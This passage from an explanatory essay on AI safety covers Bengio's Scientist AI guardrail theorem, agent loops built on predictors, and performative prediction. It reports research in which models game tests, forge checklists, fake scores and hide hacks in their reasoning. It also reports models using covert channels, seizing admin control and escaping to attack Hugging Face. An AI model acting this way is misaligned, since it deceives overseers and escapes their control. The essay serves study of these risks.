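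The same check can apply to another system's actions. Lu and Bengio imagine an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares those estimates with limits people have set. The guardrail uses the same network as the ordinary answers, so it shares the Predictor's blind spots.

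### Consequence-invariant training

Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises or selects a model based on the effects of deploying its outputs. This rule applies to the objective, the procedure that updates the weights, and the choice among checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). It covers effects that developers predict or hope for as well as those they observe. A company that releases three checkpoints and keeps the one whose forecasts turn out best breaks the rule, even if all three learned only from old data.

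The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, for example that publishing a certain recipe would lead to deaths. The objective penalises it for getting the probability of those deaths wrong, but not for the deaths themselves, so preventing them is left to the guardrail.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with chatbot training, in which developers reward the system for pleasing people and so, in effect, for the effects of its answers. Rewarding accuracy can cause a similar problem. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for all its future accuracy might lie now to get more computing power later, or might make the world simpler to predict by getting people killed. Training on a fixed record of the past removes that reward. The rule would forbid retraining the route planner on arrival times but allow retraining it on road sensors, as long as its advice did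 not affect the readings.

The safety case also gives the rule a mathematical form. Let σ be a shuffle of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every probability in the prior. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every question and every such shuffle. If someone relabels the futures, its answers change labels with them, so it has no favourite among futures that the prior treats alike. A training process is consequence-invariant if

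ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where Q_t is the Predictor after t steps and ν gives the probability of each possible update. Bengio's team proves that the exact posterior passes the test for Predictors. The proof is short, because the data lie in the past and the shuffle leaves the prior unchanged. A real network will usually fail, since its errors are lopsided, so the team imposes the condition only on the training process.

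The team illustrates the condition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. A published forecast of "up" can set the true chance of "up" anywhere between one quarter and three quarters, so a Predictor could steer the number with forecasts that all come true. Reflection about zero is one of the permitted shuffles, so an invariant Predictor that pushes the number upward at −3 must push it downward equally at 3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, which would require pushing upward at both −3 and 3. Invariance still allows it to steer the number to zero, because reflection leaves zero unchanged.

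It is unclear how much protection this gives outside such examples, because that depends on how many shuffles exist for events people can describe in ordinary language, which the team has not analysed. The exact relation between the mathematical condition and the plain rule about training signals is also unsettled. The team concedes that outsiders could hardly verify the condition by watching what a system does.

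### The bound

The central theorem concerns the chance that a training run produces a dangerous Predictor. To define "dangerous", designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, and a limit A_safe. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. The definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior P_n.

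The theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two factors, the team sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their score on J. Before training, when the weights are random, some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones with similar scores, and C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band.

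The proof starts from the total chance of a dangerous Predictor, which is the chance of landing in each band times the dangerous fraction there, added up over the bands. Each fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to one, so the total is also at most C_bad × R_shell. For example, suppose 30% of training runs end in a band where one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and 70% in a band where one in a trillion is. If training can multiply these fractions by at most 100, the total chance is at most about 3 × 10^-8, and the theorem's simpler bound is 10^-7.

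Almost all the difficulty lies in showing that the two factors are small.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the rarity of coordinated errors |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of a training signal towards harm |
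| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| The Predictor learns what factual statements mean in fields with few verified facts | Assumed, and open to testing |

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs a long series of false reassurances that fit together, and very few ways of being wrong have that pattern. The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal towards that pattern. Training could still favour it by accident if dangerous Predictors shared some feature that the training procedure responds to.

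In the interview, Bengio expressed the intuition as a question: "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" The safety case acknowledges that its theorem needs a stronger claim, that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of accuracy. Nearly all random networks produce noise, but R_shell also covers the extraordinarily rare ones that predict well, and those could be much more capable.

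The assumption about the exact posterior is also substantial, because a guardrail that checks one answer at a time can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the scaffold releases 200 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, and a one-in-a-million chance becomes about 2%. The team notes that designers would have to check the whole deployment, for instance by setting a limit on its total risk.

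### Fifty underestimates

Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail underestimates the danger of all 50 of its steps, and each underestimate has a probability of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 50 is 0.1^50, or 10^-50. If a single shared bias causes all of them, the chance is about 0.1, because whenever the guardrail misses one step it misses the rest. Even a small chance of a shared bias outweighs the chance of 50 independent errors. If the chance of such a bias is one in a thousand and the errors are otherwise independent, the plan succeeds about one time in a thousand. Making the plan longer lowers the figure for independent errors but not the other two.

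The safety case contains a more extreme example of the same arithmetic. A guardrail watches a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm would require it to let through 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the probability that a Predictor makes all 10,000 is 10^-20,000. The team points out that this is only a heuristic and that the theorem does not assume independence, since R_shell is by definition the actual fraction of dangerous Predictors. This is correct, but the tiny probability depends on assuming independence, and the theorem provides no number without that assumption.

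A neural network uses the same weights for similar questions, so it is likely to make similar errors on them. If a guardrail has not learned that agreeing with a delusion can deepen the delusion, it will probably underrate that danger in every conversation where the danger arises. That one gap in its knowledge could cause all 10,000 false reassurances, even if the Predictor has no plan to produce them.

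The team's fuller argument treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question it might get wrong. Of those dimensions, m matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, errors in those m dimensions make up, on average, m/d of the total squared error. With a million dimensions and 50 that matter, the average share is 0.005%, and by the team's formula the chance that the share reaches 1% is below 10^-9,000. But the team warns that this protection can collapse if the harmful errors line up with directions in which networks commonly err, and a shared bias is such an alignment.

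Training penalizes some shared biases. The safety case requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm, so a Predictor that broadly underrates danger will score worse on J. This does not necessarily shrink R_shell, because R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, including bands with poor scores. The penalty helps more in a refined bound that treats each band separately and gives little weight to bands that training has already moved past.

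A bias in the data is harder to catch. If the records consistently make some hazard look harmless, the exact posterior will also underestimate it. Using the theorem would not reveal the error, because the same posterior determines which Predictors count as dangerous. Bengio argues that when evidence is scarce, an honest Predictor will report uncertainty and the guardrail will then be more cautious. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help when evidence is plentiful and misleading.

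### Hidden optimisers

An inner optimiser is a search process that forms inside a trained network and pursues its own aim. Researchers worry that one could form in the Predictor even though nobody rewarded it. It would be the most dangerous kind of shared cause for the 50 underestimates, because a single mechanism would produce them all and select them to fit together.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the Predictor's theories of the world would contain hidden agendas. A theory with an agenda takes more bits to write down, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. Working out a secret plan would also use computing capacity that the network needs for accurate predictions. They added that the threat needed more research. However, a good Predictor must already contain detailed models of people who scheme,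 since it has to predict them, and the extra instructions needed to use those models might be short.

The 2026 reply does not depend on counting bits. The false reassurances must form a coordinated pattern whatever causes them, and R_shell includes every Predictor with that pattern. The theorem therefore covers inner optimisers without requiring anyone to find them. But this also means that R_shell is at least as large as the fraction of Predictors, at some level of accuracy, that contain a harmful optimiser able to get past the guardrail. Nobody knows that fraction, and it cannot be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate errors.

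Reading the Predictor's explanations may help, because it has to express its hypotheses as ordinary sentences and give each one a probability. But Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that the network could still hold beliefs it never puts into words. The team also proposes an experiment in which researchers would train many networks from different random starts, group them by score and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence, since a fraction of one in a billion is far too small to show up in any affordable number of training runs.

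### Practicality and competition

The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, written in response to the 2025 proposal, raises mostly practical objections: researchers have tried for decades to build a formal language that maps onto reality, and training on human text would again produce a model that can play malicious characters. The 2026 design partly answers both objections by using ordinary sentences instead of a formal language and by recording human text as things people said. One assumption that still needs testing is that a network will keep what people said distinct from what is true in politics or psychology, where verified facts are scarce.

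The post also argues that nobody can learn causes without acting, because a correlation may have several explanations. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. A better reply is that the Predictor can learn from other people's actions. The record of a drug trial contains the result of an intervention, whoever carried it out. Bengio added that the Predictor could estimate which new experiment would best separate two theories, and people could then run it. The objection still has some force, because a system that waits for people to run its experiments will probably learn more slowly than one that runs its own.

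One worry is that if exploring makes an AI better at science, laboratories that allow it will stay ahead. Bengio expects the reverse, because Scientist AI can use the same network designs and raw data as other models, and because explicit reasoning about causes should hold up better when conditions change. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, doubted this, arguing that companies would already be investing if it were true. Bengio answered that companies are absorbed in short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

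There is little evidence either way. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing large models with the new objective. This costs much less but, as Bengio acknowledged, loses the mathematical guarantee, because the theorem assumes a Predictor trained from scratch. The guardrails that LawZero hopes to offer first would start from existing models, so they would lack the guarantee. Training a second model as capable as the one it monitors would roughly double the computing cost, though Bengio thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, far too little to train a full-scale model.

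*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also raises Yudkowsky's old objection that someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a list of steps, one of which is to build an agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch this by estimating how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm, including harm from whatever the reader goes on to build. This works only if the Predictor can predict what the reader will build and how that could go wrong.

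### Outside the guarantee

The theorem covers only the risk that the Predictor itself turns out dangerous. LawZero's announcement excludes deliberate misuse and isolated honest mistakes. The safety case also sets aside hostile inputs, tampering with the data or the prior, and interacting Predictors. Two Predictors could each meet the bound and still be unsafe together, for example if each treated the other's answers as independent evidence. The team leaves that problem to future work.

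Training the Predictor through its own interactions, with feedback from the results, also falls outside the theorem because it would reward the Predictor for its effects. Observed consequences may still enter a later training run, but "only as ordinary contextualized observations in a future enlarged dataset". The current Predictor gains nothing from this because its own dataset stays fixed. The theorem does not settle whether retraining on successive datasets would bring the feedback loop back.

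The largest exclusion from the formal case is the agentic scaffold. Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one layer of protection among several and want separate controls on permissions, tools and network access. They describe tests at OpenAI in 2026 where about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. Better predictions of harm might have helped to stop this, but closing the channel would also have helped.

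Turning the Predictor into an agent would take little work. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a program could repeatedly ask the Predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer and include the result in the next question. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now intends to build a guarded version of such an agent. He expects similar mathematics to apply, but the published theorem does not cover it.

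## Programs that call a question-answering model in a loop

The short program that would turn the Predictor into an agent would also turn nearly any question-answering model into one. In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote most of the necessary code to illustrate how a tool would work.

### From "report" to "execute"

In simplified form, the pseudocode that Yudkowsky quoted in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* runs like this:

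```
score = build_utility_function(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best so far:
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns a request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed the software could do this about as well as a person. The predict function estimates what each action would lead to, using more data than anyone could read. The list of actions and the data are both fixed, and the last line only displays the action whose predicted outcome scores highest.

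To turn this into an agent, a programmer replaces the last line and repeats the rest:

```
repeat:
    choose best_action as before
    result = execute(best_action)
    add best_action and result to data
```

Suppose a theatre has 100 unsold seats for Friday, and the score is the number of seats an action would sell. With invented numbers, the first two rounds might look like this:

| Action | Forecast in round 1 | Forecast in round 2 |
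|---|---|---|
| Email subscribers | 60 seats | 5 seats |
| Cut the price | 45 seats | 40 seats |
| Put up posters | 15 seats | 15 seats |

In round 1 the program sends the email, but spam filters stop most of the copies and only 8 seats sell. The program adds this result to the data. In round 2 the predict function has the same weights, but its input now includes that result, so its forecast for a second email is much lower. The program cuts the price instead.

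Both new lines are necessary. If the program executes actions but keeps no record of the results, the forecast for email stays at 60 and the subscribers get the same message every round until Friday. If it keeps the record but only suggests actions, the theatre's manager gets good suggestions and decides what to do with them. With both lines, the program gets past an obstacle in one round, whereas the retrained route planner needed a week of late vans to do so.

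The goal is now in the scoring function, the memory is in the data, and the line that loops through the actions does the search. The model only supplies forecasts. If a programmer changed the score to count empty seats, the same model's forecasts would help keep people away. So the model still has no goal and has not been trained on the effects of its answers, but the program as a whole takes actions without a person deciding on them.

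The lack of a human decision matters once the list contains an objectionable action. Suppose a fourth possible action is an email falsely saying that only ten seats remain, with a forecast of 70 sales. The forecast may be accurate. A manager who saw this option in a report could refuse to lie to subscribers, but the program sends the email because it scores actions only by seats sold.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that every system built on a language model has a scaffold in some sense, even if it is only a person typing prompts. A manager who carried out the model's every suggestion without questioning it and typed in the results would complete the same loop as a program.

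### Would a tool recommend itself?

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a sufficiently good planning tool would propose turning itself into an agent without anyone asking for it. The best plan for a task makes the best use of the user's resources, including the AI. If the AI is more capable than anyone else available, the best plan for almost any task is to let it act. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could involve copying the software into an agent or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

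The argument doesn't require the tool to have a desire, although the title suggests that it has one. Suppose one option on the theatre's list is to let the program run unattended until Friday, and this has the highest forecast, at 90 seats. Karnofsky's original pseudocode will recommend it, just as it would have recommended an email if that had the highest forecast. If the list also includes a rival firm's software, with a forecast of 95 seats, the tool will recommend the rival, whereas a system that wanted control for itself would have a reason not to.

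Armstrong's argument requires a broad list of actions and a score that leaves out the value of keeping people in charge. A commenter on his post said that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. The argument doesn't apply to Google Maps because it considers only routes. It applies more strongly to a general planner, since much of the planner's value comes from considering options that nobody thought to list. The planner's designers could lower the score of actions that reduce human oversight, but they would have to decide by how much.

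The same discussion covered whether an instruction to stop would help. One side argued that a tool told to do some finite task "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would keep going. The other side replied that the tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, but carrying out that plan could still create an agent. I find no flaw in that reply.

Armstrong added that the tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. This separate claim holds only if the tool also chooses what to display for its effect on the reader, as Yudkowsky feared, but the pseudocode ranks only actions.

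People may make a tool more of an agent without waiting for a recommendation. Another commenter asked how to stop them when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

### Reward hacking without training

Most scaffolds built on language models leave more to the model than Karnofsky's pseudocode does. The program puts the task and the results so far into the model's input, and the model writes the next action itself. The model may therefore come up with the false email even if nobody put it on a list.

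*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent may retrieve its earlier tweets and make them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. Pan, Jones and colleagues call this kind of behaviour in-context reward hacking. The model pursues an objective in a harmful way during use, through feedback placed in its input, while its weights stay the same.

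Pan and colleagues distinguish two processes. In output refinement, the model keeps improving an earlier output, as with the tweets. In policy refinement, it changes how it approaches the task. For example, an agent that gets an error message about insufficient funds while paying a bill might start moving money from accounts nobody told it to touch. Pan and colleagues argue that tests on fixed sets of questions miss both processes, because the harmful output comes only after earlier outputs have had some effect, so a developer who checked only the first tweet might find nothing wrong.

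McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, measured the effect of the repetition. In one of their tasks, a busy user asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist is done. The model was responsible for some of the items but has not done them, and it is too late to start. It earns a high reward only if it edits the checklist to make the work look complete. After a low reward, the scaffold shows the model its score, prompts it to reflect on how to do better, and lets it try again with its earlier attempts still in its context.

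OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini edited the checklist in 2% of these runs (about 10 of 512), but never in 10,000 single attempts. Extra tries alone can't explain the difference, because even ten attempts per run would total only 5,120, and a behaviour too rare to appear in 10,000 attempts should appear once or twice at most in that many. In stronger models the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%, and more capable models generally needed fewer rounds.

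The task was extreme because honest work could never earn a high reward. The model could therefore learn from a low score that the honest answer was unwelcome, which it could not learn from a single attempt. The rates would presumably be lower in tasks that reward honest work. In the hardest task, reflection alone did not lead either of the two models tested to edit the code that calculated its reward. After McKee-Reid and colleagues trained gpt-4o-mini on successful runs from easier tasks, it did so in rare cases in two of three training experiments, which suggests that a habit that first appears in a loop can be trained into a model's weights.

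### Newer models and better controls

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared newer models with and without repeated feedback. They altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed the tests had cheated. On one set of tasks, the models cheated an average of 33% of the time with a single submission, and 38% when they could submit several times and see which tests had failed. On the unaltered tasks, the same feedback raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%.

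The extra feedback seems to have helped honest and dishonest work by similar small amounts, and most of the cheating happened without it. But agents on these tasks normally had several tools and could take many steps before submitting, so the single-submission condition was probably already a loop, and the five-point difference is not the whole effect of the scaffold.

A different change to the scaffold had a much larger effect. Zhong and colleagues let the agent leave the loop by requesting human help. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but it fell much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the standard version, an agent that recognised an impossible task still had to keep submitting. At least for the OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have depended on the agent having no way to give up.

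Better instructions help in some settings. On short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and point out any flawed tests. On larger projects, strict instructions lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a less encouraging 2025 test by the evaluation group METR. METR tried five versions of a prompt, including one that said "Please do not cheat", and found cheating in 70% to 95% of attempts with each version. Part of the difference may be that METR's prompts asked for proper methods or forbade improper ones, while the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* also told the model what to do when it got stuck.

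Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but clear signs that they cheat in more elaborate ways. Models also cheat outside tests. The research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found severe cheating in nearly 2% of them, with agents lying about their success or weakening the procedures for checking their work.

Some of what researchers call reward hacking may be unintentional. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, then showed six models one failing test per round. All six got worse at the real problems over the rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept improving when the tests were correct but kept getting worse when some were wrong. For most models, the most common error was to conclude that they had misread the problem and solve a different one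 that fitted the wrong test, while deliberately writing the expected answer into the code was less common.

A predictor without goals could make the same mistake. A failed test is normally good evidence that a program is wrong, but if the test itself is wrong, a model that relies on it will make a correct program worse. The loop then moves the program steadily further from what the user wanted, although nothing in it is trying to cheat.

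### Separating the loop from the model

The models in these experiments had learned from text in which people pursue goals, and most had then gone through reinforcement learning, so none of the experiments started with a goalless predictor. The scaffold might create the cheating, or it might only give a model more opportunities to cheat when it already tended to.

There is good evidence that training affects how often a model exploits weaknesses in its tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, ran 13 models through the same loop on tasks that had honest solutions. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and the same initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a weakness in the task in 0.6% of runs, and R1-Zero did so in 13.9%. Because all of their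 later training differed, the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave two small models further training that included reinforcement learning. Hacking errors rose from 61 to 196 in one model and from 229 to 855 in the other. Adding examples with wrong test results to the training reduced the second model's count to 85.

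Thaman's results also show that a model's surroundings affect how often it cheats. Cheating increased when the scaffold linked more steps together, and it rose most sharply at the fifth step, the first one whose result the agent could not check. With the same models, protecting the grading files and closing other shortcuts cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of successful work.

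Researchers could isolate what a scaffold adds by comparing a goalless model, trained only to predict from a fixed record, with a copy also trained with reinforcement learning. They would freeze the weights of both models and run each one with a single call and in a loop. In a third condition, the loop would return results from unrelated runs, giving the model just as much text but nothing useful to adapt to. If the goalless model caused harmful side effects only in the loop with real feedback, the scaffold would be responsible.

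The researchers should also reverse the goal in the code and see whether the behaviour reverses completely. Then they could ask the model for the same forecasts inside and outside the loop, with identical evidence. If its forecasts inside the loop favoured actions that served the goal, the goal would have had some influence on the model's answers.

Robotics has come closest to this experiment. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that predicts how a camera's view will change when a robot arm moves. This part of the system learned from about 62 hours of video of people operating an arm by remote control. The training used no rewards, and the videos carried no labels for the task or for whether the attempt had succeeded. To use the model, a person provides a picture of the desired result, and a search program looks for the movements a_1 to a_T that minimise

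E(a_1, …, a_T) = ‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖.

Here s is the arm's current position, and z and z_g are numerical summaries of the current view and the goal picture. P is the model's prediction of the view after the movements, and the bars give the distance between that prediction and the goal. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

This is very close to Karnofsky's loop. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. People helped by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages. A different goal picture sends the arm somewhere else with no change to the model. A model trained purely on prediction can therefore provide the knowledge in a system that pursues outcomes. The experiment tested skill, though, and provides little evidence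 about harmful side effects.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found something closer to reward hacking in such systems. In one simulated task, a search program looked for a route through a door between two rooms, using a frozen model to predict where each sequence of movements would end. Tian and colleagues carried out the program's current plan after every round of search. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the outcomes the model predicted for the plans kept improving throughout.

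The search keeps the plans with the best predictions. A plan can have a good prediction because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans of the second kind. Nothing had rewarded the model for these errors, and no part of it benefited from them. The same hazard applies to the Scientist AI guardrail if a program searches for answers that the guardrail rates as safe. But six of 13 combinations of model, task and search method lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search. Mislabelled training data also contributed to the failures in the two-room task.

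So a scaffold can make a model pursue goals and exploit errors even if nobody trained the model to achieve anything. It is still unknown whether a scaffold can also make such a model lie and forge checklists, because the language models that did so had been trained in other ways.

### Goals that people can read

If the scaffold holds the goal, people can at least read it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, defend agents built on language models partly for this reason. Such an agent keeps its goals in ordinary language, and it behaves as though it has beliefs and desires and makes plans based on them. People can therefore predict it in much the way they predict one another. Paul Christiano adds in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that people can understand the task each part of such an agent does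 and the form in which the parts communicate. Neither is likely to be true of a system trained as a single unit to get results.

The theatre's manager can open the program, see that the score counts only seats, and add a penalty for false statements. If the goal were instead spread across billions of weights, there would be no line of code like this to edit. The manager can also stop the program by ending the loop, because the model does nothing between calls.

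How much this helps depends on which parts of the work the code still does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares the language model in such an agent to the cerebral cortex. The model does most of the thinking, while separate files record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. In Smallville, a simulated town the paper uses as an example, each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The model then draws general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships, and develops the agent's plans.

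| Part of the work | Karnofsky's loop | Robot arm | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Scoring function | Goal picture | Written instruction |
| Possible actions | List in the code | Search program | Model |
| Predictions | Model | Model | Model |
| Choice of action | Code | Code | Model |
| Carrying it out | Code | Code and motors | Code |

In the first two designs, someone who reads the code knows how the system chooses. In the third, a person may have written only one sentence, and the model may have written everything that follows from it. The file can still read "sell the remaining seats" while the lie about the last ten seats is in a draft email deep in the log.

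A written plan may also present a shortcut as legitimate. In one of Thaman's runs, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. After finding that the checking program never opened the model file, it invented plausible scores and submitted an empty file. Its reasoning described this as a way to deliver a valid submission in limited time. Among models that show their reasoning, 28% of exploits came with no stated reason. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes cases where the submitted code contained a hack that the written reasoning left out or presented as legitimate. Programs that read the logs for people are only a partial remedy. Those that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but 42% to 65% on larger projects.

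Developers can also lose the advantage by improving the agent. If they train the model on the results of whole runs, the agent will probably work better, but the model may learn to pursue things that aren't written in any file. The agent's written goal would then explain less of what it does.

A loop is easy to stop only if someone knows it needs to be stopped. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company withdrew the access, repaired the flaws and continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models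 and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tasks.

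## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the world without a scaffold to act on it, because people read it and respond. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts.

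A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet side road, which is then no longer the fastest route. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them, and these predictions serve their purpose if the pupils graduate after all.

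An oracle in this position only answers questions, but its answer helps cause the event it predicts. Whether it exploits that influence depends largely on its training, and a small example shows why.

### Two best forecasts

Suppose a newspaper's predictor announces every Friday the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry over the weekend. The higher the number, the more drivers fill up early. If the forecast is p, the true probability of a shortage is

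q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once its own influence is counted. Here, q = p when p = 0.4. If the paper prints 40%, the stations run dry on 40% of weekends. A forecast of 20% would produce shortages on 30% of weekends, and 60% would produce them on 50%.

Now suppose the paper scores its predictor by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. The expected error is

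q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures inaccuracy. The second is the error that even a perfect forecaster would have because the outcome is random, and it is largest when q is one half. Substituting 0.2 + 0.5p for q reduces the whole expression to 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Forecast | True probability | Error from inaccuracy | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
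| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The total rises steadily with p, so a predictor that minimises it will always report 0, even though the stations then run dry one weekend in five. This report is somewhat inaccurate, but it gives the lowest total because a calmer town is easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about. They call it performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it brings about. In the petrol town, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

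The false forecast of 0 prevents some shortages, but the score does not reward that. Suppose that in a second town, where shortages are more common, the true probability is 0.4 + 0.5p. The fixed point is 0.8, with an expected error of 0.16. A forecast of 1 raises the probability of a shortage to 0.9 and cuts the expected error to 0.10. The same scoring rule therefore favours a reassuring forecast in the first town and an alarming one in the second, because each makes the weekend more predictable.

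### What proper scoring rules reward

Forecasters have long used scoring rules meant to reward honest forecasts. A scoring rule assigns points to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q can never expect more points by reporting a probability other than q, and strictly proper if they would always expect fewer. Squared error, counted as a loss of points, is strictly proper, and so is the −ln p loss used to train language models. If the chance of a shortage were 0.4 whatever the newspaper printed, the expected squared error of a forecast p would be (p − 0.4)² + 0.24, which only a forecast of 0.4 would minimise.

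The definition assumes that q stays the same when p changes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They treated a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast has a higher expected score.

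Such situations are the normal case. If the function linking forecasts to events is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. In the petrol town, lowering the forecast from 0.40 to 0.39 creates a gap of 0.005 between forecast and truth, which adds 0.000025 to the squared error. It also makes shortages slightly rarer, which reduces the error from chance by about 0.001, or 40 times as much. This happens because the error from a small departure from an honest forecast grows with the square of the departure, while the error from chance changes roughly in proportion to it. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a fixed point at exactly 50%, where a small shift in the true probability barely affects how predictable the event is.

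A different scoring rule changes the size of the distortion. Under the −ln p loss, a forecast of 0 would incur an infinite loss if a shortage occurred, so the best-scoring forecast in the first town is about 0.18, which makes the true probability 0.29. For yes-or-no questions scored by squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the forecast can differ from the true probability by at most half the strength of its influence. The influence in the petrol town is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual difference is 0.2. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

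For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. But any such rule must penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might stand to lose millions of dollars for imprecision near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and a model trained this way might forecast much worse in the range where penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. Changing the score is therefore a poor way to get honest forecasts, and it makes more sense to examine how training uses the score.

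### How the training method decides

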